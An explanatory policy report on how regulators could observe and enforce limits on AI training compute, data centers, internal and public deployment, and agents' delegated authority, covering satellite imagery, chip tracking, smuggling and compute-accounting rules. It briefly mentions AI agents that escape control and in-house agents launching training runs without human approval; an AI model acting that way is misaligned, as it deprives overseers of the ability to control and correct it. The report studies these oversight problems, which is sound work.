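# Observability and enforceability of limits on AI training, deployment and agent autonomy

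## Four things a limit could apply to, and what it takes to enforce one

A limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that restricts what AI developers or their customers do. A government could cap the computing power used to build a model, or restrict the model's release to the public, the developer's own use of it, or what an AI system may do on someone's behalf without asking. Each of these rules needs an outside regulator, meaning a body that does not control the developer. This could be a domestic agency, a foreign government or an international inspectorate. How well the regulator can enforce a rule depends heavily on which of the four things it limits. A data center for AI is a large industrial building with a power line running into it, so it is easier to observe than the permission that lets a piece of software spend money unsupervised, which may be one entry on a settings page.

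The choice became a practical matter in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI. They did not name a quantity to slow down, and Fortune (2026) called the letter "notably careful and slightly vague."

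### One model, from data center to bank account

Take an imaginary model that a large company builds and sells over about a year.

The company first fills a data center with chips designed for AI. The processing they do is *compute*, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or in chip-hours. Analysts compare sites with different hardware by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents, where one equals the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The same chips could train a new model or serve an existing one to customers, and each such job is a *workload*.

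Then the company trains the model. *Training* adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs are good enough. *Training compute* is the total number of operations that go into this, and it is the quantity that governments have so far done most to regulate. The arithmetic is simple:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

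An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That puts the imaginary model above 10²⁵, the threshold past which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares that threshold with the 10²⁶ reporting line in a US executive order, since revoked, and with Britain's looser benchmarks. All three attach duties to training but not to running the finished model.

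Running the finished model to produce outputs is called *inference*, and the company's own staff usually do it first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. The paper separates this *internal use* from development because the system is already doing real work. Employees may run a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and they may let it read private code, write experimental code and launch further training runs. A limit on internal use might cap the compute for such work or bar some of the tasks.

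*Public deployment* follows some months later. The company can either keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (an API), or publish the weights as an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, copy, alter and run.

Finally, a customer uses the model as an *agent*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent in its glossary as an AI that can plan toward goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Suppose an accounting firm gives the agent an email address, a login to the firm's payment system with a ceiling of $5,000 a month, and permission to approve invoices under $500 on its own. Those accounts, ceilings and permissions are its *delegated authority*. If the firm raises the ceiling to $5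 million, the potential for damage grows a thousandfold, though the weights don't change. The change also has almost no physical footprint. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal AI agents that have escaped control, notes that serving the underlying model takes substantial computing infrastructure, but an agent that calls the model over an API can run from a consumer laptop.

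Real models do not move through these stages so neatly. A developer may use a model internally for months and never sell it. The quantities also overlap. An in-house agent that launches training runs on its own initiative involves internal use, delegated authority and training compute, and a rule on any one of these would cover only part of what it does.

### Seeing, checking and stopping

*Observability* is how much an outsider can learn about a quantity without the developer's cooperation. *Verifiability* is whether an outsider can check the developer's claim about the quantity, with the developer's cooperation, to a known margin of error. *Enforceability* is whether an outsider can detect a breach, attribute it, and stop or punish it soon enough to matter. These are distinct properties, and two cases show that a quantity that is easy to observe can still be hard to control.

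If a company publishes the weights of a model that it had promised to keep on its own servers, the breach is easy to observe. The download page is public, and a regulator can fetch the file and test it the same day. But by then other people have fetched it too, and the Singapore Consensus describes the risks of a model as spreading "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released." The regulator can still fine the company, which may discourage others from doing the same, but it cannot recall the copies. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off access to it. Fortune reported that in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls and then restored access.

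In the other case, a company has promised that no AI system will start a training run without a named employee's approval. Outsiders can't see whether it keeps that promise. Kwon and Casper list the signals a public product generates (user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage, scrutiny from competitors) and find that internal use generates none of them. But an inspector with a legal right of access could open the records of the system that schedules jobs on the chips, list the training runs and match each one to an approval. If the company keeps decent logs, this would take perhaps an afternoon.

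An inspector checking approval records sees only what the company has disclosed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two jobs. The first is to check that *declared* compute, the chips and workloads a developer has reported, was used as the developer says. The second is to check that no large *undeclared* compute exists, whether in a known data center or a hidden one. An inspector who finds the approval records in order has done part of the first job and none of the second. Someone must also have known to send the inspector, a problem Kwon and Casper call circular because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel.

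A breach may go unpunished even when an inspector has proved it beyond doubt. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who does not expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. Suppose a developer stands to earn $2 billion from a breach, with a 90 percent chance of detection and a fine of $100 million. Its expected penalty is $90 million, far less than the gain. Better detection would barely help, because even certain detection would raise the expected penalty to only $100 million. After half a century of treaties, *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) still called the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes," and cited North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

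### Five questions to ask of any limit

Ifft reduces verification to whether anyone can detect the illegal activity, who decides that it is illegal, and what the response should be. For AI it helps to divide the ground more finely:

1. Does the activity leave a trace that an outsider can find without cooperation?
2. Can anyone measure it?
3. Can the outsider attribute it to a particular company or person?
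4. Does the outsider see it in time?
5. Can anyone stop the act or reverse it?

Of the four, compute leaves the clearest trace. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends it as a point of control partly because large-scale development needs large clusters of physical equipment, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding one, and it gets weaker as the object gets smaller. Ifft recalls that it took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles, even though inspectors had unlimited access and Scuds are large.

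**Measurement.** A limit needs a unit, and the unit needs definitions. The START I nuclear arms treaty contained 124 definitions, even though it covered physical objects such as missiles and bombers. Training compute can be measured in FLOP, but nobody has a comparable unit for authority. An agent with one powerful password may have more authority than an agent with fifty trivial ones. If a meter at a site with 100,000 chips is accurate to 5 percent, the work of 5,000 chips can fall within the margin of error, and Baker and colleagues count "thousands" of high-end chips running for several months as large-scale use.

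Policymakers may also choose a less suitable limit because it is easier to measure. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's safety case. They use training compute thresholds as a proxy instead, because the science of AI safety is too immature to define the better rule. Some dangerous development could therefore continue even if a regulator enforced the thresholds perfectly.

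**Attribution.** Evidence of a violation is of little use if it doesn't identify who is responsible. The UN board warns that developers can rent data center capacity in another jurisdiction, so the owner of the building and the owner of the workload may be different companies under different laws. Attribution can be even harder with agents, because a payment or login shows that an account acted but may not show whose software was behind it. The Singapore Consensus includes traceable identity among its ten principles for managing agents.

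**Timing.** Enforcing a limit requires detecting a violation early enough to intervene, a constraint nuclear inspectors have worked with for decades. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group, quotes the formal objective of their inspections as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material." Timeliness and significance matter for AI too, but the time available to respond varies widely. A large training run lasts months, so a regulator that learns of it in the sixth week can still intervene. Weights can spread in hours, and an agent with payment access can empty an account before anyone has read the alert.

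**Stopping.** A regulator with jurisdiction can order a company to halt a training run, take a service offline or revoke an agent's logins, but no such order exists for published weights. These orders prevent further activity but don't undo what has already happened.

A limit can still be enforceable despite a bad answer to one question. If internal use leaves no outside trace, a legislature can largely make up for this by giving inspectors access. But an open-weight release cannot be undone, so a limit on it has to work before the release.

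### A domestic agency and a foreign state

Whether a limit can be observed and enforced also depends on who is checking. Where the law allows, a domestic agency can demand logs and other records, enter offices, question staff and fine a company that refuses. Kwon and Casper point to precedents in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, concluded in an August 2026 response to the employees' letter that domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, through the threat of legal action alone.

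The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill from 2025, would let regulators request code, data and weights, but Kwon and Casper observe that regulators would already have to know which companies to investigate.

A foreign state cannot compel anything, so it has to rely on its own intelligence services and whatever access the other side grants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects nuclear sites by consent, which states give by signing safeguards agreements. It does not punish anyone. Baker and colleagues note that it refers apparent breaches to states for enforcement, chiefly through the UN Security Council. An agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, so a refusal carries some information, but much less than the logs would.

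Governments may also refuse for reasons unrelated to cheating. The UN board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff," in which even basic facts such as a data center's location or capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. In the international case, the government that could compel a developer to hand over its records may itself be hiding the breach. It might own the data center or want the model for its military.

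Of the twenty tools for governing AI at the inference stage in Ansari's survey, fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that is running the models itself. IFP similarly concludes that governments wanting reliable international agreements now would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Enforcing limits only at home avoids that difficulty but, as IFP also warns, could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. An American inspector could check the approval records in the earlier example in an afternoon once Congress had granted access, while a Chinese inspector would first need a treaty.

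## What buildings, power and chip records reveal about computing capacity

Anyone can buy a photograph of a developer's data center, although a foreign inspector may need a treaty to read the developer's records. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, combines such photographs with permits and company statements in a public database of AI data centers. The 96 sites listed could together draw 19.6 gigawatts (GW) at full load, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

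The database covers capacity, the most that the chips at a site could do. A site's capacity is the same whether its chips are training a new model, serving an old one or sitting idle. Epoch notes that these sites draw, on average, 60 to 80 percent of the power they could draw.

### From a cleared field to a chip count

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers learn of most data center sites through news stories, company announcements, social media and other people's databases. These sources often give only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the large buildings there and found that they matched those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

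From above, an AI data center looks like a warehouse with unusual equipment around it. Cooling units with fans on top line the walls or cover the roof, backup generators stand in rows beside the building, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten meters per pixel, are sharp enough to show when the land was cleared. Epoch needs commercial images at about 30 centimeters per pixel to count the fans.

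Permits fill some of the gaps. A US data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators because they emit pollution, and the permit lists how many there are and the capacity of each. The total can be used to estimate the site's peak power demand, since companies often size backup power to match it, although this is less and less true of the largest sites. Applications can also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, sometimes before any construction is visible. But plans change, and many local governments, especially outside the United States, don't put these documents online.

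The conversion from pictures to power relies on heat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment has to match the load. Epoch's researchers took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. They then estimate *IT power*, the electricity available to the computing equipment:

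IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. On one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW. But the method depends on recognizing the equipment correctly. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

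### One building in Abilene, Texas

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has eight buildings. Epoch had six sources for the total power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy. The rest is arithmetic:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 147 MW ÷ 1.4 | 105 MW |
| Power per chip, including its share of the server and network | 1.2 kW × 1.74 | 2.09 kW |
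| Number of chips | 105 MW ÷ 2.09 kW | about 50,000 |
| Capacity | 50,000 × 2.54 | about 127,000 H100-equivalents |

The 1.4 is Epoch's default ratio of a facility's peak power to its IT power. For Google, Amazon and other very large operators, which tend to run more efficient buildings, the default is 1.2. Using 1.2 here would raise the count by almost 9,000 chips, to nearly 59,000. The 1.74 comes from the specifications of the Nvidia server that the building uses, and covers processors, memory, networking and other equipment besides the AI chips.

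Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives nearly the same result, with 103 MW of IT power and 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in the first building. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't a blind test, because Epoch used power and chip figures that Crusoe, the site's developer, had already published.

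Epoch estimates that the IT power figures in its database are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For the Abilene building, that would mean a range of roughly 75 to 150 MW. A regulator enforcing a cap of 100 MW per building could not prove a breach from such an estimate alone. Accuracy may be worse at unfamiliar sites, because Epoch tuned its cooling model on some of the same reference data it uses to measure the errors. Epoch has also lowered its figure for Colossus 2, SpaceX's well-known data center in Tennessee, from 1,246 MW to 946 MW.

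Data centers take long enough to build that observers have ample warning of new computing capacity. Workers began clearing land for the first Abilene buildings in May 2024, and the first building was fully running about 16 months later. Epoch dated that building's opening partly by the cars parked neatly outside, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the building next door.

### The same method in Inner Mongolia

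Abilene is easy to observe because its owners want investors to know about it. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a better test of what an outsider can learn about a rival state. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that they ruled out powerful AI chips there. In the other two, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

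Satellite images also showed signs that three of the four buildings were running. In one image, what looks like water vapor hangs over a cooling tower. In another, some fans have colored "ghosts," which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture.

Because a picture of a roof doesn't show how full the racks are, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity by the occupancy rate reported for the area, about 76 percent, which leaves 170 MW for the three running buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred the number and type of chips from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into use four months after it is sold. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

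The 90 percent interval for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the top is nearly four times the bottom. Even the top is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's roughly 1.1 million, so an American analyst can be fairly sure that Horinger doesn't rival the largest US site. But if China promised to cut Horinger's capacity by 20 percent, the analyst could not tell from estimates like these whether it had done so, unless it visibly removed equipment or closed a building.

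### Checking companies' claims against pictures

Satellite images can be more decisive when the question is about something visible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from the United Arab Emirates. The data center company Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations. If the metal features in later images are the structures Khazna meant, they were only nearing completion in August. Either way, the schedule for the first phase slipped from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

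The other case involved a legal limit. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI, Musk's AI company, had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, below the 15 that officials had by then approved permanently. The first evidence came from an airplane hired for the purpose, although the federation argues that a satellite image would have been enough. Turbines stand outdoors and look much alike, so they are unusually well suited to a limit that outsiders can check. The federation is more cautious about chips, and calls satellite images a tool for verifying construction and visible infrastructure "rather than for measuring compute."

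As the federation recounts, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to extract. Epoch's results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. They were largely right about chips. The chip type came from company statements at Abilene and from sales estimates at Horinger, rather than from satellite images.

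### What the database misses

On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because the world total is also an estimate, based on chip sales. Coverage was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch started with the largest American sites and has been expanding from there, and it mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so most of the missing capacity is probably not secret.

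Some gaps will be harder to close. Sites under 100 MW attract less news coverage, and Epoch warns that many of them together could hold a significant amount of compute. The federation says smaller data centers may occupy ordinary commercial buildings with no distinctive equipment outside. It also doubts that analysts can reliably find even large sites from imagery without a tip about where to look.

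Some AI data centers have no visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack.

The developer using a building may also be unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch says the arrangement for a given building is often secret. This secrecy hardly matters for a cap on buildings, but a regulator would need to see the rental contracts to enforce a cap on each developer's total compute.

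### Following chips from the factory

The other way to measure capacity is to trace chips to their owners. Regulators are helped by the concentration of the chip industry. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and that the chips need a specialized kind of memory that is scarce. Huawei is the leading designer in China, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates its total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

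Because so few companies make the chips, a government could keep a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and location, and require owners to report every resale. Epoch's estimates of sales and ownership are a rough substitute, since they give totals by company but don't trace individual chips. A registry would still not identify who uses the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for "Know Your Customer" rules, like those that require banks to check their clients' identities, on the grounds that without such information the US government cannot know how China uses its compute.

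Chips are also small and valuable, so people smuggle them. The United States has required licenses for sales of certain advanced chips to China since 2022, and has loosened some of the rules since December 2025. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with its chips into China. He attributed the smuggling to a buyer far down the supply chain, "our customers' customers' customer," according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

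Huang's account of one customer, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, shows how a physical check can fail. Data centers often keep new computers in their boxes for weeks or months before installing them. Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect the shipments it had received. Huang testified that the customer apparently "didn't want us to look at all the boxes." Nvidia then stopped selling to the company. Huang said he had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. A supplier can stop selling to a customer it suspects, but doing so doesn't reveal where the earlier shipments went.

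### Asking the chip where it is

A chip could also report its own location. In one version, ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a two-millisecond round trip can be at most about 200 kilometers away. The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal. The owner could still fake a closer location by extracting the chip's secret key and having a machine nearer the server reply instead.

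Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in.

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It relies on attestation, in which a chip is identified by its digital signature, and Nvidia supports this only on its two newest generations of chips. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the US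 Commerce Department uses the records in audits and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about as many as two of the eight Abilene buildings hold. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to a company that refused.

Even a perfect location check would miss remote use, because a Chinese company can rent chips that stay lawfully in a Malaysian data center. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that US lawmakers raised both remote use and smuggling. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access, and Nvidia says it applies them worldwide, but enforcing them requires customer records, which a location check does not provide.

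In early December 2026, no US statute required location checks. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 and were negotiating in late 2026 as part of the annual defense bill. The chip industry's trade association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

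The act may also demand less than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and would let the department choose among several kinds, including pings and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that unless inspections are random or at very short notice, the owner can move the evidence first. The Megaspeed episode supports this objection, because a company that can keep inspectors away from some of its boxes can also take advantage of knowing the inspection date.

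### How much could a state hide?

A covert data center still needs power and has to shed heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the "massive chillers" that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating are hard to hide. Thermal cameras may help where ordinary ones fail. The Federation of American Scientists points to a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that maps heat at 3.5 meters per pixel. The Federation leaves the use of such images on data centers to future research. Intelligence agencies can presumably see more than either group can with commercial imagery.

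Chip supply limits how much computing capacity could be hidden. To match Colossus 2 in secret, China would need nearly 1.5 million of Huawei's 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold only 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026. Smuggled parts would not remove this limit soon. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

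A smaller stock would be much easier to conceal. If a government diverted a tenth of those 910C chips, it would have about 90,000 chips, or 69,000 H100-equivalents, which would need around 145 MW at Horinger's efficiency. Two sites of under 100 MW each could hold them, and Epoch is most likely to miss sites of that size. The missing chips would not stand out in the sales figures either, because Epoch has yet to locate about half of the world's capacity.

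Smuggled Nvidia chips would add to this. Based on Epoch's cost estimates for Abilene, $1 billion of smuggled hardware would provide nearly 50,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Horinger runs today. The Justice Department has investigated alleged smuggling rings that moved over $160 million of Nvidia chips to China. By the same estimates, those chips would provide several thousand H100-equivalents, which is within what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale use.

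A hidden stock of chips matters more when the limit on training is stricter. In late 2025, Epoch projected that, on current trends, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A covert cluster of 100,000 would be minor by comparison, but in 90 days at 40 percent of peak it would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, thirty times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If a treaty held every developer to that threshold, the cluster would put its owner far ahead of everyone who complied. Enforcing a strict cap would therefore require inspecting much smaller buildings and keeping far more complete chip records than enforcing a loose one.

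## Why a limit on training compute is harder to check than a limit on data centers

The chips in a data center limit what its owner could train. Most laws that mention compute instead concern the number of operations used to train one model, which doesn't appear in photographs, permits or sales records.

### Thirteen days in one building

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model from its size and the amount of text it learns from:

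training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

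6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about 10²⁶.

One Abilene building, with its 50,000 chips, could finish the run in about 13 days, and it would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after 32 hours. This assumes that the chips run at 35 percent of their peak speed, which is about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each in the 8-bit number format that some developers now use for training. In the older 16-bit format, which the H100-equivalent figures are based on, each chip is half as fast and the run takes about 25 days. The European Commission (2025) counts every operation equally, whatever the format, in its guidelines for AI developers, which include the same "6 ×" formula.

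A satellite image can show a data center but not the training runs inside it. The same building could complete 28 runs of this size in a year, or none if it spends the year serving customers, and nothing changes on the outside when a run crosses a legal limit. A regulator also has less time to act than with the largest runs, which last months. If it learned of this run in the sixth week after the start, the run would have ended about a month earlier.

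Outsiders can't easily apply the formula either, because leading companies seldom publish both numbers. It also needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, as many large ones now do. When developers have disclosed too little, Epoch AI has inferred training compute from benchmark scores. It searched two leaderboards for Chinese models that outscored models known to have used just under 10²⁵ FLOP. That is sensible for a survey, but a regulator could hardly rely on it, because it infers compute from capability, which the compute figure is supposed to indicate.

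### What counts toward the legal thresholds

A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" under EU rules, as quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and its developer takes on extra safety duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, and the bill also had a threshold in dollars, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

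None of these laws forbids a training run. A true cap would look more like a treaty proposed in 2025, which would ban training above 10²⁴ operations (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The Abilene building can perform that many operations in a little over three hours.

All of these rules require a decision about which computing to count. Modern training involves more than the main run. Developers also train on *synthetic data*, which is text written by another model. They use *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher," and they build *reward models*, which grade a model's answers so that training can reinforce the good ones. The Commission's guidelines leave out much of this computing. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly all the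 computing that a developer uses on a project.

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data open to everyone | Exempt | Exempt if it came free from others |
| Teacher model used in distillation | Exempt | Counts, unless it is someone else's open model |
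| Reward models | Exempt | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Exempt | Counts, with some gray areas |
| Safety testing | Exempt | Exempt if it adds no capability |

The rules for counting compute can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ operations on a teacher model and 9 × 10²⁴ on a student trained from it. The student falls just below the EU's threshold under the Commission's rules, but stricter rules that include the teacher's compute put it at more than ten times the threshold. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that learned partly from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for V3, which excluded the cost of training R1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended counting only the end-to-end training run, without discarded branches. Casper and colleagues object that developers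 could then move work into exempt activities.

A limit on training compute would be harder to apply than a limit on data centers because a company's basic research may contribute to several models or none, and someone has to decide how much of the compute it used counts toward each. One proposal would therefore require itemized reports that an auditor can check, with a reason given for every estimate and exemption. It would also add a separate cost threshold, since a developer can use less compute by paying people to write training data.

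Even under agreed rules, the total is approximate. The European Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Developers can base the estimate on either the model's size and data or chip records. An inspector with access to both could compare them. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, lists such comparisons among the ways to verify a declared run. If the chip records show twice as many operations as the estimate from size and data, the inspector can ask the developer to explain the difference. Neither method would reveal a run that the developer left out of both sets of records.

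### The case for counting compute anyway

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, set out why regulators might still want to use training compute. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Nobody can build a highly capable model without a great deal of training compute.
2. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts.
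3. Training on that scale takes place in a few large clusters that a regulator can find.
4. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, so the number is a rough guide to danger.

Barnett adds a practical reason to limit training itself. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so enforcing limits after training would mean monitoring far more hardware.

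All four premises were fairly safe when the EU drafted its threshold. According to Epoch AI, pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text, then accounted for 90 to 99 percent of all training compute.

### Getting the same model for less

Better algorithms weaken the premise that capable models need a great deal of compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow end and in about seven months at the fast end, so a regulator can't make one plan that suits both rates.

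DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the slow end of the range. Released in December 2024, it outscored the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. DeepSeek reported using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵. The compute needed for roughly GPT-4's ability therefore fell sixfold in 21 months, or nearly threefold a year, from above the EU's threshold to well below it. Distillation accounts for some of the reduction.

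Training a student model by distillation can take very little compute. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 percent of the training compute. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Both methods depend on a model that somebody has already trained. Reaching a new level of capability therefore still seems to require large amounts of compute, but much less is needed to match it afterwards. A compute threshold can slow the leading developer, but it becomes less and less effective at limiting the others. *California SB 53* (2025) warns that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

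Barnett would lower the threshold over time and restrict research that makes training more efficient. This would make enforcement much more intrusive. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, but concedes that governments may not give foreign inspectors access to classified programs. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviews with human researchers will reveal even less.

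### Capability that the total misses

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, counts toward the EU and California compute totals. But an operation of reinforcement learning can improve a model much more than an operation of pre-training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably the same model with added training in step-by-step reasoning. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent, partly because o1 could work longer on each question. The added training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training. Two models with the same total can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

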